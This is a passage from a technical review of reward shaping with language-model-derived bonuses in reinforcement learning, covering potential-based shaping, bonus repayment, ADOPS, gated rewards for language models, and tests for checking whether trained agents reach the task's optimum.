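A system described in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has more experimental evidence behind it. GPT-4o writes a short program that works out which subtask a simulated robot is on and how much of the whole task it has completed. The system uses this measure of progress as the potential. The program runs without the language model, so scoring every step takes little compute.

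They compared it with Du and colleagues' similarity bonus, with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward function directly, and with expert-written rewards. With five runs per method, their system learned faster on nearly all tasks. On two hard tasks, including standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15 percent of the time.

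These differences are large, but the potential form may not be the cause. The robot's policy also receives a description of its current subtask, and GPT-4o's measure of progress may be more informative than the other rewards. The paper's theorems restate earlier results about shaping, and they don't cover how fast a neural network will learn.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) also uses learned progress scores for robots as potentials. Its proof, like that of Hounwanou and colleagues, assumes the task never ends, so designers who use either method on tasks that end have to set the terminal potentials to zero.

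### Safe potentials can still slow learning

In tabular Q-learning, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates, a result Bahrpeyma credits to Wiewiora (2003). An agent that starts with estimates of zero and receives the bonus behaves like an agent without the bonus whose initial estimate for every action in state s is Φ(s). This holds only if the agent's rule for choosing actions depends solely on the differences between estimates. The bonus therefore gives the agent a head start if the potential is good, but a bad potential leaves it with wrong estimates to correct.

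In the blue room, the potential is λ, so the equivalent agent starts with an estimate of λ for staying. If its estimate for leaving is already correct at 0.81, the step size is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, its estimate for staying falls by 1 percent each time it stays. It first prefers to leave after about 21 updates if λ is 1, about 250 if λ is 10 and about 480 if λ is 100. Leaving is the best policy throughout, but the agent takes longer to learn this when the weight is larger.

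Hounwanou and colleagues accept that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. Even changes that make no difference in theory can affect how a neural network learns. Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes all returns equally, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which such a shift measurably improved learning.

### Taking the bonus back

Many language bonuses aren't changes in a score. For instance, a model may reward the agent for completing a command or for an action that looks sensible. Converting such bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy is easy to get wrong. Forbes and colleagues note that a 2015 method for turning any reward into a potential-based one can change the optimal policy.

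Another approach is to let the agent have the bonus and take it back later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), from the same group as Forbes and colleagues, proves that this preserves the optimal policies under three conditions:

- The program takes back every bonus in full before the episode ends.
- It takes back a bonus only after the agent has received it.
- The size of a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

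The amount taken back must have the same discounted value as the original bonus. Later rewards count for less, so a bonus of 1 requires a repayment of 1/γ^k after k steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, it grows like a debt with interest of about 1 percent per step:

| Steps until repayment | Repayment for a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 640 | 620 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 4,500 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

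Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode had worked in small environments with episodes of up to 640 steps. But episodes of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, and Forbes and colleagues observed final penalties of around 10¹⁹. The agents almost immediately learned to stand still on every step, so they never scored. A huge penalty at the end is correct in theory, but a network that learns from it can't also learn from ordinary rewards of about 1.

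The method also requires the episode to end. Without a time limit, an agent that stays in the blue room forever never repays anything.

A shorter delay keeps the total still to be subtracted small. In trials with one run per delay, shorter delays did better, and a delay of one step did best. With that delay, the agent receives each new bonus minus 1/γ times the previous one, which is potential-based shaping with the latest bonus divided by γ as the potential. In the blue room, the agent gets λ for its first step and loses about 0.11λ on each further step it stays. But the reward for completing a command is taken back one step later, which leaves little incentive. This may explain the correction's poor results in Montezuma's Revenge.

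In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) train agents on tasks such as "put the red ball next to the green key" and give them a bonus for completing relevant simpler instructions, such as "go to the red ball". They take the bonus back only when the agent succeeds at the full task. Taking it back after failures as well would not change the best policy, but every failure would then have a return of zero, as it does without the bonus. They were concerned that this would remove much of the bonus's benefit.

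Agents therefore keep their bonuses when they fail, and the weight has to be small enough that no failure is worth more than the slowest success:

λ < γ^H × r_H / n

Here H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last step and n is the number of simpler instructions. In one of their tasks, H is 128, n is 36 and r_H is 2, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the weight would have to be below about 0.015. A designer who knows that good solutions finish well before the time limit can use a larger weight.

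In tests on six grid-world tasks with three runs each, ELLA learned faster than plain PPO and LEARN on most of them. It didn't help on one task, where the simpler instructions were about as hard as the task itself, and it helped only slightly on another, which had more than 1.5 million possible instructions.

### Correcting the bonus for each action

Forbes and colleagues also developed a method, ADOPS, that adjusts the bonus for each action without taking it back later. It uses one critic for extrinsic return and another for the bonus:

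- If an action is worse for the task than the policy's average, the program lowers its bonus, if necessary, until its combined value is just below average.
- If an action is at least as good for the task as the average, the program raises its bonus, if necessary, until its combined value is at least average.

In the blue room with the raw bonus, a weight of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that leaves at once has a combined return of 0.81 + 0.3 = 1.11. Staying one more step and then leaving would earn 0.729 + 0.3 + 0.27 = 1.299. Because staying is worse for the task, the program cuts the bonus for staying on that step from 0.3 to just under 0.111. This lowers the combined value of staying to just under 1.11, so leaving at once is better.

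An agent that has already learned to stay forever is harder to correct. Staying has a combined return of 3, while leaving has 1.11. Leaving is better for the task, so the program adds 1.89 to the bonus for leaving, but this only makes the two returns equal. If the agent sometimes leaves, its average extrinsic return rises above zero, staying becomes worse than average, and the program lowers the bonus for staying. If it never leaves, the returns remain equal and it has no incentive to start.

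The proof avoids this case by assuming that the agent won't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy that is better under every mixture of the two. Forbes and colleagues consider this reasonable for any competent learning algorithm. But it is a strong assumption when rewards are sparse, because agents then often stop trying the action they need.

ADOPS also depends on the extrinsic critic. If the agent has never reached the goal, the critic assigns a value of zero to both leaving and staying, so the correction doesn't favour leaving. This is why ADOPES, the version that did best in Montezuma's Revenge, strengthens the correction gradually as the critics improve.

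ADOPS can keep useful bonuses that repayment would cancel. For example, a bonus equal to the extrinsic reward doubles every return, so it can't change the best policy. Repayment would remove this extra signal because it forces the bonus's total to be the same for every action. ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged if its value estimates are exact.

### Bonuses only for right answers

When a program can check a language model's answers, the designer can give the bonus only to right answers, which is called gating. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earns 1 plus a bonus for resembling an expert's written solution. A wrong answer earns 0, or slightly less if it is badly formatted. Apart from that small format penalty, a right answer always earns at least 1, so the bonus can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

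An answer's similarity to the expert's solution is the cosine between their gradient-based vectors. A gradient is the direction in which training on a text would push the model's output. The bonus is 0.5 times the amount by which an answer's similarity exceeds the average for the right answers in the group, or zero if it is below average.

This changes which right answers the model prefers. On six problems that the model solved by different methods, the similarity averaged 0.45 for answers using the expert's method and 0.13 for the others. In a group with one answer of each kind, the average is 0.29, so the first earns a bonus of 0.08 and the second earns none. The difference is small, but GRPO's normalisation scales it up to full size when every answer in the group is right. The model therefore learns to favour the expert's method even if another works equally well.

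Gating can also reduce accuracy, because it ranks finished answers, while a model has to choose a method before it is certain whether the answer will be right. Suppose the expert's method succeeds 72 percent of the time and another method 75 percent. With a bonus of 0.08, the expert's method has an expected reward of 0.72 × 1.08 = 0.778, compared with 0.75 for the more accurate method. ELLA's limit on λ has the same weakness, since it also compares individual episodes instead of averages. The problem would disappear if the model could write a right answer every time, because the best policy would then never give a wrong one.

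Their bonus improved accuracy over plain GRPO on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The gated bonus for short answers that Li and colleagues tested lowered accuracy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. A right answer earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on how another model rates the structure and efficiency of its reasoning, and a wrong answer earns 0. This can change the set of optimal policies, although they claim to prove that it doesn't. For example, two right answers rated 0.9 and 0.4 earn 0.98 and 0.88. Always giving the second answer is optimal for correctness but not for the combined reward.

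The proof presents the rating as a potential, but the finished answer's rating remains in its sum, which violates the terminal condition. The potential of an unfinished answer also depends on whether the finished answer will be right, which isn't known yet.

The reward still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 44.0 to 46.0 percent on mathematics and from 27.9 to 31.1 percent on tests of science and general reasoning, compared with rewarding correctness alone. It probably helped because it ranks correct answers against one another, which a bonus that left all the optimal policies unchanged could not do.

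### Requirements that a safe bonus can't add

If a bonus can't change the best policy, it can't add a requirement that the extrinsic reward leaves out. For the delivery robot, skipping the bell earns 0.81 and ringing it earns 0.6561. With a potential-based bonus, or one the program takes back in full, the difference between them is the same at every weight. ADOPS would lower the bonus for ringing until skipping the bell was better. These methods also can't create a lasting preference for the front door, because two doors that are equally good for the task remain equally good.

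A gated bonus can express some requirements, since it can change which successful outcome is best. If the robot earned an extra λ for having rung the bell, but only when it delivered the parcel, ringing would be worth 0.6561 × (1 + λ), which exceeds 0.81 when λ is above about 0.23.

Gating fails when the requirement conflicts with the test for success. Suppose a user wants a language model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the program marks that answer as wrong. A gated bonus is added only when an answer is marked correct, so "I don't know" gets no reward however large the bonus weight is, while a guess is sometimes right and gets rewarded. The designer would have to change the extrinsic reward so that "I don't know" gets a higher reward than a wrong answer.

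## How can one check whether a run recovered the task's optimum?

Designers usually can't prove that an agent has found the best policy for its task, because they don't know how much reward the best policy would get. But they can look for signs that a better policy exists, or that a faded bonus still affects what the agent does. The tests that take the least compute use one run, while the most informative ones need several new runs.

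### What a high return can hide

The agent that turned left for a reward of 0.5 never learned the longer route on the right, which was worth 1. Its return was steady, so nothing in its own record showed that a better route existed. The NetHack agents that hallucinated the Oracle, by contrast, collected the full reward for success, and only someone who watched them play could tell that the reward itself was wrong.

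Sometimes the designer knows the maximum return and can compare the run against it. In a small grid world, a program can calculate it exactly. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, an agent that succeeds in 99 percent of episodes has little left to gain except speed. Speed can still matter, since a route that is 20 steps too long loses 18 percent of the return at a discount factor of 0.99. A game like NetHack has no useful maximum, so the designer can only compare policies with each other. Finding a better policy proves that the agent missed the optimum, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the agent reached it.

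### Tests on a single run

The first test is to log the extrinsic return and the bonus return separately, recording the bonus before multiplying it by λ. The combined return is a poor measure of progress. An agent in the blue room that switches from leaving to staying can raise it while its extrinsic return falls to zero. The combined return also drops as λ fades, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

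Next, the designer freezes the policy and scores it on fresh episodes using only the extrinsic reward. If the agent reads the instruction, or a language model chooses some of its actions, the designer should remove that help too, unless the agent will have it in real use. Bahrpeyma recommends scoring agents on the task reward throughout training, because a rising bonus is not evidence of better performance at the task. More episodes make the score more precise. An agent whose true success rate is 90 percent could easily score anywhere from 84 to 96 percent over 100 episodes, but the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent over 1,000.

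Watching some of the successful episodes and logging a second measure of success also helps. For the Oracle task, logging how deep the agents went would have exposed the trick, because they succeeded without leaving the first level.

The third test is to save a copy of the policy when λ reaches zero and then keep training. If the return rises, the agent was still recovering from the bonus. If it falls, the agent needed the bonus to maintain its skills, and the saved copy may be the better policy. A flat return is ambiguous, because recovery can take several times as long as the bonus lasted, and the return may barely change for much of that time. Training at zero weight should last at least as long as the bonus did.

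### Tests that compare several runs

An agent trained only on the extrinsic reward should get as much experience as the agent with the bonus, counting any steps spent on pretraining or designing the bonus. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Agents trained on its standard reward reached an average return of 453 after 1,000 episodes. Agents trained on a reward that a language model wrote and revised reached 525, but the revisions used up to 600 extra episodes. Agents trained on the standard reward for 1,600 episodes reached 882.

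If an agent trained only on the task's own reward does better, the agent with the bonus has missed the optimum. In *FuRL* (2024), simulated robot arms trained for a million steps on each of ten tasks. Arms given a bonus from a model that compares images with text succeeded 28 percent of the time on average, compared with 37 percent for arms without it. The bonus reduced success at opening a door from 50 percent to zero, though it raised success on a reaching task from 60 to 80 percent. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar effect from a rule given directly to the agent. In a basic version of the Atari game Kangaroo, the agent learned near-optimal play without the rule, but learned much less well when told to go up whenever it was on a ladder.

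If the extrinsic-only agent does worse, the bonus helped, but both agents may still be far from the optimum.

Repeating the run with different starting weights shows whether the final policy depends on the weight. If higher weights lead to worse final policies, the bonus is probably doing lasting damage. If lower weights do worse, the agent probably needed more guidance. *FuRL* tested several weights and found that large ones usually performed poorly, while small ones could make learning slow or erratic.

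The designer can also restart exploration from the final policy, using only the extrinsic reward, for example by raising the entropy bonus for a while and then lowering it again. A second copy should train for just as long without the extra exploration, to separate the effect of exploration from that of more training. If the exploring copy ends with a higher return, the original policy wasn't optimal. If it doesn't, there is probably no easy improvement nearby, but there may be a distant one, such as the ten-move route on the right, which random play would almost never complete. To look for such a route, the designer can start some episodes one move from the goal, then two moves away, and so on, if the simulator allows it. Each stage then adds only one unfamiliar choice.

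### Changing the instruction

The most direct test for a lasting effect of the bonus is to train two groups of agents that differ only in the instruction behind it, which is helpful for one group and misleading for the other. Both bonuses fade to zero at the same step, and both groups then train for equally long on the extrinsic reward alone. If their final policies differ by more than chance would explain, the bonus has had a lasting effect, provided that no old bonuses remain in replay memory, the critic or the normalisation statistics.

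The misleading instruction should earn the agent about as much bonus as the helpful one early in training. Otherwise the test also changes the bonus's effective weight. If the policy reads the instruction, both groups need the same text once the weight is zero, because different inputs alone could change behaviour.

The instruction should also be wrong in a consistent way, because random errors don't push the agent towards any particular bad habit and so are only a mild test. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, replaced one or two of the skills in a language model's advice, such as finding the key, with random actions. Agents still learned faster with this advice than with none, although it guided their exploration and initial value estimates and wasn't used as a reward.

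One can also control the errors by replacing the language model with simple rules. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023) did this in Montezuma's Revenge by comparing the agent's path with stored paths for each instruction. One rule rewarded only a perfect match in the right order, while a looser one also rewarded steps in the wrong order. A designer can then trace a difference between agents to a known kind of mistake.

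Here is an example with invented numbers. The task is the same choice between left (worth 0.5) and right (worth 1), ignoring discounting. Each group has six agents with different random seeds. The bonus lasts for the first half of training, and the returns come from the end of training.

| Instruction | Extrinsic return of each agent (invented) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go right" | 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
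| "Go left" | 0.96, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| No bonus | 0.97, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

Each agent either learned the route on the right or didn't, which the averages don't show. Five of the six "go right" agents learned it, but only one of the "go left" agents did. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. With 12 agents per group and the same proportions, that probability would be about 0.3 percent.

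The "go left" agents did about as well as agents trained only on the extrinsic reward, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed a problem. A different instruction led other agents to a better policy, which did reveal it. In this example, the lasting effect comes mainly from the good advice.

If the gap between the groups shrinks with further training, the agents are recovering and need more time. If the groups earn the same return but behave differently, like robots that use different doors, the two behaviours are equally good under the task reward. If the groups end up with the same policy, the test has found no lasting effect of the instructions, but the policy may still be bad. For example, if neither instruction had mentioned the right, almost all the agents might have ended at 0.5.

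### Diagnosing a bad bonus from its logs

Wang and colleagues tested whether a short trial run can reveal what is wrong with a bonus in time to repair it. A language model writes a reward function, and an agent trains with it for 500 episodes. A program then sends the agent's success rate, its average reward and any warnings back to the language model, which can revise the function up to three times. Finally, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes. (These numbers are for nine grid worlds. The study also included four simulated robots.)

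They describe three types of failure:

- In reward flooding, frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The program warns of this when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 percent of the time.
- The language model may misunderstand the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions.
- The bonus may be too weak to guide the agent. The program suspects this when the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 percent. It was rarer than the other two.

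In one case, the first reward function gave the agent 0.01 for every step on which it held a key, which rewarded delay. The agent succeeded 29 percent of the time in the trial run. After three revisions removed this bonus, a new agent succeeded 99 percent of the time. The table lists average success rates over ten runs for five of the grid worlds.

| Task | No bonus (%) | First version (%) | After revision (%) |
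|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best without any bonus. The designer could learn this only by comparing them with agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone. Extra training doesn't explain the gains on the first two tasks, because agents without a bonus reached only 4.7 and 12.9 percent with the same total number of episodes.

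It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the gains, because the revision prompts also listed common mistakes to avoid. Wang and colleagues later tested three language models on two tasks, giving them this guidance and a full description of the environment from the start. None of the six differences between the first and revised versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better prompt.

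The warnings can also be wrong. Hopper has no test for success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. These warnings led the language model to remove useful parts of the reward. On KeyCorridor, switching off that warning raised success from 71 to 100 percent, though with only three runs. A warning is therefore a good reason to watch the agent, but it doesn't justify changing the bonus on its own.

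The study also suggests that if a language model writes the bonus, the designer should have it write several versions and test each one. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across different reward functions, but only 0.3 points across training runs with the same function. Ten runs with one function would have looked very consistent and would not have revealed the variation between functions.

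### A bonus that failed when a shortcut appeared

A bonus can pass all these tests and still fail when the environment changes. Metoyer (2026) showed this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, using a bonus found by automated search rather than derived from language.

The agent has four simulated needs, which it relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and using a door or box. The bonus is the resulting fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs. Metoyer searched for the best settings on two grid worlds, then tested the chosen bonus on those and on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search hadn't used. The bonus kept a constant weight of 1, so the experiment didn't test fading. The table gives the average success rate over all of training and how many of 20 agents solved the task.

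| Task | Task reward only | With the searched bonus |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 28.6%, 8 solved | 83.7%, 20 solved |
| UnlockPickup | 0.3%, 0 solved | 34.9%, 8 solved |
| KeyCorridor (not used in the search) | 0.4%, 0 solved | 45.7%, 4 solved |

Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey-8×8 with a shortcut. An action that normally does nothing now set all four needs to zero, which earned the bonus for relieving them. Average success fell from 82.9 to 13.6 percent, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with the bonus did worse than agents with only the task reward, although Metoyer had not planned a formal test of that difference.

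The bonus return averaged 0.637 per episode with the shortcut and 0.592 without it, and its maximum was about 0.640. A designer who logged only the bonus would have missed the failure and concluded that the shortcut had improved training.

The critical weight doesn't explain the failure either, because the best policy for the combined reward still solved the task. An agent could use the shortcut once, collect nearly all the available bonus and then solve the task for the extrinsic reward. More likely, the agents failed because the shortcut removed their guidance. Three of the needs never grow back, so once an agent has reset them, picking up the key or opening the door earns no bonus. The agents' behaviour late in training fits this explanation. They used the shortcut on 7.9 percent of steps, less than the 14.3 percent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, and their choices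 were still fairly random overall.

Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found the same weakness in a hand-designed bonus. Adding a modest penalty for using the reset restored performance. For a language bonus, a comparable shortcut would be an action that changes the caption without making progress. Metoyer recommends including such shortcuts in the environments used to choose a bonus. A designer can add one and check whether agents still learn the task.

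### What to change after the tests

If an agent trained only on extrinsic reward does as well as the agent with the bonus, the simplest choice is to drop the bonus. If the agent earns a lot of bonus but does badly at the task, and lowering the bonus weight improves its extrinsic return, the lower weight is better. If the agent earns the bonus by repeating the same action, it is better to correct the bonus so that it doesn't reward repetition. Lowering the weight might also work, but it would weaken the useful guidance too.

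If the extrinsic return is still rising when training ends, the fade should finish earlier, or training should continue longer. If the return falls as the weight approaches zero, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may need a later fade or a corrected bonus that can stay on.

If the final policies depend on the instruction, a lower starting weight or an earlier fade would reduce the damage from bad advice, but also the benefit from good advice. More exploration after the fade would help agents leave a bad policy and would not weaken the advice. Correcting the bonus may not be enough, because a corrected bonus can still affect which policy the agent learns.

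The designer should choose the new settings with one set of random seeds and test them on another, because picking the best of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky candidates. In Metoyer's search, the top candidate's score fell from 0.707 to 0.587 when new agents trained with it on fresh seeds.

If the agent succeeds in an unintended way, or stops meeting a requirement once the bonus is gone, the designer has to rewrite the task reward. The comparisons then have to be rerun, because returns under the old and new rewards measure different things.
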